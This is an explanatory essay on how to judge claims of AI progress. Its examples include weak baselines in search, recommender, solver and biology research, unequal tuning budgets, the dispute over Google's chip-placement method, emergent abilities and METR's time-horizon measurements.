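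BERT was first used to rank search results in January 2019, on passages from web pages with real queries from the Bing search engine. The score depends on the position of the first relevant passage, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on down to tenth. BM25 scored 0.165 on the test queries. The best system on the leaderboard on 2 January scored 0.281, and BERT scored 0.359 on 7 January. Lin, Nogueira and Yates report that at least two other teams confirmed BERT's effectiveness within a few weeks.

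That collection was new and had plenty of training data, whereas Lin's complaint was about collections with little. But BERT soon did well on Robust04 too. Dai and Callan (2019), in *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling*, found that it beat their baselines by about 10% on short keyword queries and 20% on queries written as full sentences. Keyword methods get little from words such as "where" and "in", but BERT could use them to infer the searcher's intent.

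Nogueira, Jiang and Lin broke the old record in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2020). They used T5, another pretrained transformer, to re-rank the results of BM25 with query expansion, which raised the score from 0.290 to 0.384. T5 had learned to rank from the Bing passages alone, not from Robust04's judgments, so tuning to this test can't explain the gain.

Two other differences, query length and model size, could explain part of T5's better result. T5 read the full-sentence version of each query, while the keyword search used the short version. Dai and Callan's margin was larger on full-sentence queries, which suggests that the ability to use the longer query is part of what the model adds. Nogueira and colleagues also acknowledge that their advantage over earlier BERT systems may simply come from using a bigger model, and the smallest T5 model reached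 only 0.320. Neither difference changes the fact that neural search had finally passed the strongest older result, though by only about 4%.

By then Lin had changed his mind. In December 2019 he published *The neural hype, justified!* in the newsletter that had carried his complaint, writing that he wanted to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". According to a Japanese account of the episode, *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク* (欅, 2022), he accepted that BERT and related models had improved search substantially and thanked Google for releasing the code and pretrained models.

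Lin's complaint was largely right about the neural models of 2018. It was a poor guide to those of 2019, because pretraining supplied much of the knowledge about language that the earlier models couldn't learn from a few hundred queries. A forecaster who had read only the complaint might have dismissed BERT as more hype. The forecaster would have done better to ask whether BERT differed from the failed models in a way that mattered, and then to compare it with the same strong older methods. Lin had already identified those methods, which made BERT's success easier to recognize.

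BERT has since become an older method that newer ones have to beat. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022, since updated to cover work up to May 2026) compares methods for sorting texts into categories. Many recent methods first turn the texts into a network of linked words and documents, but on most datasets these don't beat BERT-style models trained on the task. Some lose even to logistic regression, a simple statistical method that uses only word counts. Larger generative models do better when there are few training examples, but Scherp and colleagues find that a smaller model trained on the task usually wins when there are enough. Published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same dataset differ by up to 13 percentage points, so it can be hard to know what score a new method has to beat.

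### Recommender systems

Neural networks also became popular in recommender systems, the application Tang's quantum-inspired algorithm was meant for. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 relevant papers proposing a neural recommender in four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018. They asked the researchers for any missing code or data, waited 30 days, and were able to reproduce the results of seven papers.

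"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" compared seven neural recommendation systems with simple methods tuned for the comparison. It kept the datasets, evaluation procedure and best neural settings from each system's original paper. The simple methods were mainly nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend what similar customers chose or products similar to those a customer already has. They often beat six of the seven neural systems.

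One of the losing systems, called CMN, had been tested on data from the review site Epinions. The test hides one product that each user chose and checks whether it appears among the system's top five recommendations. CMN succeeded for 42% of users, well ahead of the nearest-neighbour methods. But recommending the five most popular products to everyone, which the original paper hadn't included as a rival, succeeded for 54%.

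The seventh system, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then compared it with SLIM, a linear method from 2011. On Netflix data, Mult-VAE included slightly more of the relevant films in its lists, but the two were practically equal on a score that also rewards placing those films near the top. Whether the claimed advance survives therefore depends on how strong a rival it is required to beat.

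The larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), has the same ambiguity. It reports that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems. None of the complex systems was consistently better than older methods that also learn from data, such as linear models.

The same weak rival can appear in paper after paper. Several later papers used a 2017 system called neural collaborative filtering as a state-of-the-art baseline. Nearest-neighbour methods beat it on one of its two datasets, and SLIM, a method from 2011, beat it on the other, so a new network could improve on it and still be worse than an older method.

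### Solving equations

Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how air flows over a wing or how heat spreads through a metal plate. Standard programs solve them approximately, and many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answers faster. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers claiming that a neural method outperformed a standard one on an equation related to fluid flow. Of these, 60 (79%) either compared the methods at unequal accuracy or used a standard method much less efficient than the best available. Another two were doubtful, and the remaining 14, which seemed to have used a strong rival, tended to report smaller improvements.

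A weak baseline doesn't prove that a claim is false, so McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison for ten papers, using a stronger standard method as the rival. The standard method won in seven of the ten.

| Reported result for the neural method | Result against the stronger rival |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
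| 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The first of these is the most cited paper in the review. It compared its network with a standard solver on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. McGreivy and Hakim used a more efficient method on a grid of only 7 by 7, which reduced the network's speed advantage from about a thousandfold to sevenfold. Neither figure includes the time needed to generate the training data and train the network, which matters if the user only wants to solve a few equations.

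The published papers also leave out many negative results. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on another neural approach, physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Only seven reported the speed comparison anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers, 80% put the comparison in the abstract. A forecaster who counts announced successes in such a field will learn little about how often the method works.

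### Predicting what genes do

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Testing every gene, let alone every pair, would be very expensive, so several groups have built large neural models to predict the results. Some of these are foundation models, pretrained on data from millions of cells much as language models are pretrained on text.

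In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other neural models. The first task used data from an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

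The rival method added the effects of activating each gene alone. If a gene's activity is 5 in an untreated cell, 6 after activating gene A and 7 after activating gene B, the additive rule predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 after activating both. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet every neural model had a substantially larger error.

The additive rule can't predict the most interesting cases, in which two genes together do something that their separate effects don't suggest. In these cases, the neural models also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change from the untreated cell. For single genes absent from the training data, no model consistently did better than predicting the average of the training results.

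Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took unusual care to treat the neural models fairly. They used the same datasets as the papers that introduced three of the models, and they asked every model's developers to check the study's code. One team sent a correction, but it made their model's results worse, so the paper reports the original version. However, the study covers only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and three of the foundation models weren't built for this task.

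The study also found that a simple linear model pretrained on gene perturbations from a different dataset consistently beat all the others. Pretraining on perturbation data therefore improved the predictions more than pretraining on general cell data, which added little.

Other groups have found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) describe a simple method that outperformed the best neural ones. In tests on ten datasets using the *Systema* evaluation framework, simple averages performed about as well as three established models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

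Most of the replies concern the scoring. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that several recent benchmarks have found measures on which foundation models perform better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure according to what biologists want to do with the predictions. The rival with the lowest average error may be useless for some purposes. For example, a biologist can't use a rule that always predicts the average to choose which of two untested genes to study.

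### Greedy rules and graph networks

An independent set in a network is a group of points with no direct links between them, and finding the largest one is a standard hard problem in optimization. In *Combinatorial optimization with physics-inspired graph neural networks* (2022), Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber trained a graph neural network, which passes information along the links, to search for such sets. They reported that it matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables.

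Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi replied in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2022). Their greedy rule picks a point with the fewest links, deletes its neighbours and repeats. It found much better solutions than the neural network and was about 10,000 times faster on problems with a million variables.

Schuetz and colleagues replied that the critics had picked one unrepresentative problem, on sparse networks where greedy rules are expected to do well. They presented improved results and cited evidence that their approach can beat greedy rules on denser, harder cases. That is a reasonable defence of the approach in general, but the original paper included independent sets on sparse networks as one of its examples, so the greedy rule was an obvious rival to include.

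### A neural gain that survived: protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years a contest called CASP gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet published. The groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures.

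CASP largely removes the problem of choosing a rival. The people who know each older method best enter it themselves and want it to win, and nobody can tune a method to answers that are still secret. McGreivy and Hakim recommend CASP as a model for other sciences.

DeepMind's neural system AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next-best method's was 2.8 ångströms. The result has held up, and most of the leading groups in the 2022 and 2024 contests built on AlphaFold. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The structures of RNA molecules and of antibodies attached to their targets were still difficult to predict in 2024, but no older method is a serious rival for single proteins.

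### How many claims survived

| Field and study | Claims examined | Survived the stronger rival | How the sample was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search, Lin | 2 papers | 0 | Picked as examples of a problem |
| Document search, Yang and colleagues | 5 neural models | 1 | Models for document ranking in one toolkit |
| Document search, pretrained transformers | 1 family of methods | 1 | Picked in hindsight as a success |
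| Recommenders, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 7 papers | 1 against simple methods, 0 consistently against a tuned linear one | All relevant papers at four conference series, if reproducible |
| Recommenders, larger follow-up | 12 papers | 1 against simple methods, 0 consistently against older learned ones | Reproducible papers from leading conferences |
| Equation solving, McGreivy and Hakim | 10 papers | 3, two of them with a far smaller gain | Mainly highly cited papers on simple problems |
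| Gene perturbation, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 7 models, 4 of them built for such tasks | 0 | Prominent models, on datasets from the original papers |
| Independent sets | 1 method | 0 on sparse networks, disputed elsewhere | Critics responded to a prominent paper |
| Protein structure | 1 system | 1 | Picked in hindsight as a success |

Researchers seldom spend months rerunning a result they already believe, so the sample contains too many suspect papers for the third column's total to show that most announced advances in frontier AI are false. The recommender studies are the least affected because they took every relevant paper from certain conferences, but they could only judge the ones with working code and data. The two successes are no more representative, and the two recommender samples overlap.

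The gains were also mostly small. Mult-VAE's original paper reported an advantage of about 3% over its best baseline, and the neural search papers that Lin criticized reported gains of a few hundredths of a point. A stronger rival can easily cancel gains that small. It is much less likely to do so when a new model finishes a long programming task that every earlier system failed, because there may be no older method that can do the task at all.

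The size of a gain alone isn't a safe guide, though, since some of the thousandfold speedups in equation solving also disappeared. A speedup is a ratio, and a slow enough rival can make it large. A claim to have solved a problem nobody could solve before doesn't have this weakness, provided someone has really looked for an older solution.

The fractions can still inform a forecaster's prior for similar new claims, such as a claim that a neural method beats a standard one by a few percent on an academic dataset. They should count for much less when the method differs in a way that matters. For example, BERT had already been released by early 2019, when four of the five neural search models that Yang and colleagues tested had failed to improve on the strong baseline.

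## Giving both methods equal tuning, data and compute

Lin suspected that most of the gains in the two neural search papers he criticized came from unequal tuning. Before training a model, researchers choose settings such as its size and how fast it learns, and the score can depend heavily on these choices. They usually try several combinations, each called a trial, and report the best score. That score tends to rise with the number of trials, even though the method is the same.

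Suppose two methods are identical, and the accuracy of each varies between settings as a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected score is 70% for one trial, about 71.5% for the best of 10, and about 72.5% for the best of 100. A group that runs 100 trials of its own method and one of its rival's will therefore typically report an advance of about 2.5 points. Even if the group gives the rival 10 trials, the apparent advance is about 1 point.

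Whether the gain lasts depends on why the scores vary. If some settings really are better, the tuned system will keep its 72.5% on new questions, so a level claim could be true even though the attribution claim is false. If the scores vary only through luck on a small set of questions, the gain will disappear on new ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an extreme example, a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no rule could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. A common evaluation method still reported gains of about 60%, because the optimization favoured assignments whose benefits the predictive model had overestimated.

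### Reading curves of the best expected score

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the best score they would expect from each number of trials, instead of only the best score they got. If the settings are chosen at random, the trials already run are enough to estimate this:

Expected best of n trials = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the different scores v, and P is the share of trials with a score in the given range. The best score in n trials is v or lower only if all n scores are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n are below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v.

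Suppose four trials of method A score 30, 34, 36 and 40, and four trials of method B score 36, 36, 37 and 37.

| Number of trials | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 36.9 |

The curves cross between one and two trials. Method B is better for someone who will try only one combination of settings, and A is better for anyone who will try more. The estimate for A at four trials is below 40 because the formula treats each trial as a fresh draw from the four scores, so four draws sometimes miss the best one. The curves can't show what would happen with more trials than the researchers ran.

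Dodge and colleagues found that the better method can depend on the tuning budget. They ran 50 trials each of two methods for judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network was ahead with more. In another comparison, they measured the budget in hours. Earlier researchers had concluded that it was better to leave a pretrained language model called ELMo unchanged than to train it further on the task. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion for budgets between about 6 hours and a day. With 10 days, further training was better, and with less than 2 hours it was better not to use ELMo at all. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a later critique of their estimator for expected accuracy, reports that the budget can also reverse a comparison between a small and a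 large model.

When two methods' curves of score against tuning budget cross, which method is better depends on the budget. AI companies can do a great deal of tuning, so a forecaster interested in frontier models should look mainly at scores at large budgets. A method that is ahead only at small budgets is easier to tune, which is useful but doesn't raise the best achievable score.

Giving both methods the same number of trials can also give them unequal compute. If one trial takes an hour with the older method and ten hours with the new one, 50 hours of compute allows 50 trials of the older method but only five of the new one. If scores are normally distributed, tuning then improves the older method's score by about 2.2 standard deviations and the new one's by about 1.2. A comparison with five trials each would miss the older method's larger gain.

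Researchers often leave out the information needed for such comparisons. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything they recommend reporting. They also estimated how much tuning some published results had required. One required about 18 days on a graphics processor (GPU), which the paper hadn't mentioned.

### Older methods that caught up

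In 2017 the standard neural network for predicting text was still the LSTM, a design from the 1990s that reads one word at a time and updates a memory. Papers had reported better results from several newer designs, including one produced by an automated search. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis et al., 2017) used the same automatic tuning program on the old and new designs. The standard LSTM beat the newer designs and set records on two widely used datasets.

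*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported much the same result. Its ordinary LSTM beat the previous record on one of these datasets by about 1 unit of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. Most of the improvement in language models had therefore come from better tuning and from techniques that stop a network from memorizing its training text, rather than from the new designs.

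Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, had a comparable problem. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave and colleagues (2020) found that researchers proposing new training objectives had often changed the network, the image processing or the optimizer as well. Some had also used test-set results to guide training. Published accuracy had risen dramatically, but with these problems fixed, the newest objectives were only slightly better than the classic ones, and sometimes no better. They add that if a gain doesn't exist, the theory offered to explain it must be wrong too. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a persuasive explanation of why a method works until a fair comparison has shown that it does.

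### Underreported baselines in 2026

These problems persist in graph learning, which makes predictions from networks such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, and found that 67.1% of the papers gave at least one method a significantly worse score than another paper had already reported for it.

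Suppose a paper reports 70% for a baseline when the record for any method is 80%. If another paper had already reached 75% with the same baseline, the first paper made the gap look twice as large as it was. The difference between the two baseline results was at least this large, relative to the gap, in 38.5% of the cases Ritzert measured. Even very simple baselines could be stronger than they looked. In 57.3% of the papers that used the Cornell dataset, every graph method did worse than the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the links.

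The 67.1% figure probably exaggerates how often researchers neglected their baselines. A paper with 30 baseline results has about a 70% chance of including at least one low score even if each result has only a 4% chance of being low. The best score recorded for a method is also the best of many attempts, so it may partly reflect luck. Ritzert acknowledges that his database may combine results from different test procedures. But the share of individual results that were low reached 29.6% on one dataset, so counting whole papers doesn't fully explain the problem. Low scores were less common on a group of benchmarks with a maintained public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best score.

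Graph learning is a small field, but researchers have also misreported baselines in reinforcement learning for language models.

### Tuning by AI agents

AI agents can now run the trials themselves, proposing a change to a system, testing it and keeping it if the score improves. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a process keeps changes that don't help. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies types of forest. The process tested every change on the same 2,000 examples. Sun and colleagues then checked the accepted changes on 50,000 examples that the process never used.

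Under the simplest rule, which accepts the change with the largest gain, 75 of about 390 accepted changes in 30 runs made no improvement on the separate examples. The worst of the rules they tested had a false acceptance rate of 20.7%. There are three reasons for these errors:

- Choosing the best of eight changes favours lucky ones.
- Over 200 rounds, there are many chances for a useless change to pass.
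- Later proposals build on earlier results, so the process gradually adapts to the particular examples in the test.

The final systems were still much better than the original. Under the simplest rule, accuracy rose by 7.04 points on the separate examples, and the gain measured on the reused test was only 0.43 points higher. A forecaster should therefore distrust the number of improvements an agent reports, but needn't assume that the total gain is false, and can check it by testing the final system on fresh examples.

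Sun and colleagues also propose a remedy, REUSE, which shows the agent only which change, if any, was accepted and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible decision sequences grows. With 2,000 test examples, REUSE accepted no false improvements and reached nearly the same final gain, 7.02 points. A standard statistical correction also avoided false improvements but gained only 2.35 points. The experiment covers a single classification task, and the guarantee requires a test set that has played no part in development. Public benchmarks often don't meet this condition, because developers can study the questions.

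### The dispute over Google's chip-placement method

A rerun can be as unfair as the comparison it is meant to correct, as a long dispute over chip design shows.

A block, or section, of a computer chip can contain hundreds of macros (large components such as memories) and millions of tiny logic cells. Where the macros go affects the chip's speed, power use and wiring. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to place the macros one at a time. The agent was rewarded for a low proxy cost, a quick estimate combining wire length with how crowded the wires and components are. It was pretrained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, then trained for up to six hours on each new block.

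Mirhoseini and colleagues reported results "superior or comparable" to those of human experts on all key measures, and better than those of an academic program called RePlAce. But they had run RePlAce mostly on its default settings.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then reran the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google had published code, but outsiders couldn't read some important parts, so the group had to reconstruct them. Even basic settings were unclear, since the 2021 paper weighted crowded wires and crowded components at 0.01 each in the proxy cost, the code used 0.5 and 1, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both.

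One of the methods compared with Google's was simulated annealing, which dates from 1983. It makes random changes, such as swapping two macros, and sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck. Cheng and colleagues ran 320 copies in parallel for 12.5 hours and kept the best result. They concluded that annealing and human experts did better than Google's method.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the rerun had not tested the method they published. It had left out pretraining, collected experience with 26 processes instead of 512, and used half as many GPUs. Training had stopped too early on all four circuits with complete training records, and the circuits used older manufacturing technology. The lack of pretraining is the most serious objection, because the ability to learn from earlier chips was the main advance Google claimed. On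 one circuit, an agent without pretraining had needed 48 hours to approach the result a pretrained one reached in six.

Cheng and colleagues had some excuse for leaving out pretraining. They point out that Google had not provided scripts for it, and that Google's documentation described results without it as comparable or better. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code had always supported pretraining, which only meant running it on several examples. In 2024 Google released a pretrained model, named AlphaChip in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, so outsiders could test pretraining directly.

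Cheng and colleagues compared Google's reinforcement learning method with simulated annealing in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They used Google's pretrained model, raised the number of processes collecting training data to 256, doubled the suggested length of training and added 7-nanometre circuits. They kept eight GPUs, citing earlier advice from Google researchers that this was enough. They also improved annealing by periodically copying the best layouts to the other annealing processes.

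The new results partly support Google's objection. On a large circuit called BlackParrot, in one of three manufacturing technologies, pretraining lowered the proxy cost from 1.057 to 0.970. But annealing reached 0.878 with about 900 processor-hours, against 21,500 for the pretrained agent. Across all nine combinations of three circuits and three technologies, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six and Google's method in three. On the larger circuits, human experts beat the pretrained agent on the final chip measurements in five of six comparisons. These measurements matter more than the proxy cost, which predicts them poorly.

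Google's level claim still has good support, because by late 2022 the company had used 50 of the method's layouts in three generations of its AI chips. The attribution claim is much weaker, because on public circuits learning from earlier chips helps, but not enough to beat a well-tuned older method consistently. Google's method may do better on the company's own chips, which resemble those it was trained on. Goldie and colleagues report that it beat two commercial programs on most of 20 blocks from Google's chips in a blind internal test, but outsiders can't repeat that test.

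### A checklist for reruns

A forecaster should judge a rerun as strictly as the original claim.

| Question | In the chip dispute |
|---|---|
| Did the rerun include every stage of the new method? | The first left out pretraining. The second used Google's pretrained model. |
| Could it reproduce a known result? | On a test circuit released by Google, the second achieved a slightly lower cost than Google had reported. |
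| Did the new method get enough compute and training time? | The first used 26 collecting processes and the second 256, against Google's 512. The second also doubled the suggested training. |
| Did the older method get more tuning? | Cheng and colleagues improved annealing but left most of Google's settings at their defaults, much as Google had done with RePlAce. |
| Were the test problems of the right kind? | The second added modern circuits, but Google's own chips remained private. |
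| Did the rival exist when the claim was made? | Annealing did. So did a commercial program, whose 2019 and 2020 versions gave results similar to the later one's. |
| Is the difference larger than the variation between runs? | On one circuit, Google's method without pretraining had an average cost of 0.949 and annealing 0.926. The standard deviation was 0.010 for both. |
| Who ran it, and did the inventors check the set-up? | Kahng had helped create RePlAce. Google engineers gave advice, but the method's lead inventors saw the first rerun only after publication. |

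When only one method can learn from past examples, withholding those examples from both to equalize the data removes the ability being tested. It is fairer to keep pretraining and count the compute it uses. In the 2021 paper, pretraining took 20 GPUs for 48 hours, or 960 GPU-hours, and each new block took up to 96 GPU-hours more. The maximum total per block is therefore 1,056 GPU-hours if Google designs only one block, and about 115 if it designs 50.

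An unequal rerun can still be useful if the forecaster knows which method it favoured. A method that wins despite a handicap has passed a harder test than an equal comparison. For example, Goldie and colleagues point out that their method beat RePlAce even without pretraining in the first rerun. Annealing's win on BlackParrot is similarly impressive because it used about a twenty-fourth of the compute. But if the handicapped method loses, the handicap may be the reason, and the forecaster should change the estimate only slightly until someone runs a fairer test.

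## Checking whether the measure produced the jump

Even when two models have the same inputs, tuning and compute, the scoring rule can make a modest difference between them look dramatic. On a ten-step task with all-or-nothing scoring, like the one in the opening section, a model that gets each step right with probability p passes with probability p¹⁰ if errors at different steps are independent.

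| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.99 |

Going from 0.90 to 0.99 per step raises the pass rate from 0.35 to 0.90. Someone who saw only the last column would think that models had been useless for years and then suddenly became competent. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts errors by another factor of ten but raises the pass rate by only nine points, so progress seems to have slowed.

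### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, forecasters will get little warning.

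Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. On six of the tasks they also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because sharp rises also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The loss also didn't help them predict the size at which the score would rise.

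Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that emergent abilities may be a mirage. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols in each answer were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains, they argued that the abilities had seemed emergent because they were unpredictable and that a continuous measure made them more predictable, without objecting to all-or-nothing scores as such.

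Counting wrong symbols has its own weakness, because it ignores how far off an answer is. If the correct sum is 4,237, the answers 4,236 and 9,237 each contain one wrong digit, although one is off by 1 and the other by 5,000. A smooth curve might therefore reflect a model learning what answers look like before it can add.

Some jumps also appear under other measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested language models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability each model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. On a question with four options, a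 model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, and one that gives the correct option 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12. All three measures began to improve only once the loss on the training text fell below a threshold.

Developers can usually predict the loss of a larger model, so once they know the threshold, they can estimate when a model will cross it. But they can't find the threshold until a model has crossed it.

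Chance can produce jumps too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the order of the training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the share in the successful cluster rose gradually. A laboratory that trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the probability of success increased smoothly.

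The same team found a similar pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5. They reset its last layers with 80 different seeds and retrained it on a mixture that included some MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's scores split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at or above chance. The failing models had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. Part of the well-known jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning the format rather than the subjects.

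The dispute is unresolved. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes even with measures taken inside the network. In October 2026, the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested. A jump on a single all-or-nothing test is therefore weak evidence of a real threshold. The evidence is better if the jump persists under several continuous measures, but it may still reflect a lucky random seed, and hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model dozens of times to check.

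Even where smooth scoring removes the jump, success on the whole task may be what matters. A customer wants a program that works, and an attacker who fails at the ninth of ten steps doesn't get into the network. The model that scores 0.90 is far more useful and more dangerous than its predecessor, which scored 0.35, so the level claim is true. The smooth measure is useful because it gives a warning. If errors per step have fallen from 20% to 10% to 5% at six-month intervals, a safety team can project 2.5% for the next interval, which implies a pass rate of about 78% on a ten-step task. The earlier pass rates of 11%, 35% and 60% are harder to extrapolate.

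### When the test runs out of hard tasks

Time horizons also depend on how reliably an agent gets through long chains of steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. If every step has the same independent chance of failure, an agent with 99% accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.5% accuracy has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length, so an exponential rise in time horizons may reflect an error rate that halves at regular intervals. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so the relationship is less exact in practice.

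The curve that METR's standard method fits to each model's results has this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the results. When a model succeeds on most short tasks and fails on most long ones, the results on either side of the 50% point determine it fairly well. When a model succeeds on nearly everything, the estimate of that point depends on only a few of the longest tasks.

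This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite contained only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the human completion times for many of the long tasks were guessed rather than measured. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least sometimes and four reliably. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that even a recently expanded suite was nearly saturated.

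To see how sensitive the estimate becomes, suppose for simplicity that all 19 long tasks take exactly eight hours and β is 0.6. A model that passes 11 of them then has a horizon of about 12 hours, and a model that passes 13 has one of about 20 hours. Someone could announce a two-thirds increase in the length of task AI can handle when the only evidence is two more passed tasks.

Saturation means the model did well, so it is still a poor reason to dismiss the model. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours on similar software tasks, if anyone could still measure it. Even the bottom of the interval was above five hours, so the uncertainty was mostly about how far the model's ability extended beyond the test.

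Cotra also doubts that the concept works for much longer tasks. People usually divide a project lasting months into smaller pieces, just as a school test of 100 questions is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. If agents can divide projects as well as people do, an agent that reliably handles two-week tasks may be able to handle much larger ones with little further improvement.

Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress either. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They allowed the relationship to curve, which predicted held-out results better, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore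 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler, tested the effect of errors in the human times. Experts set these times for 29% of the tasks, usually because too few people had succeeded. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the analyses changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler did not test.

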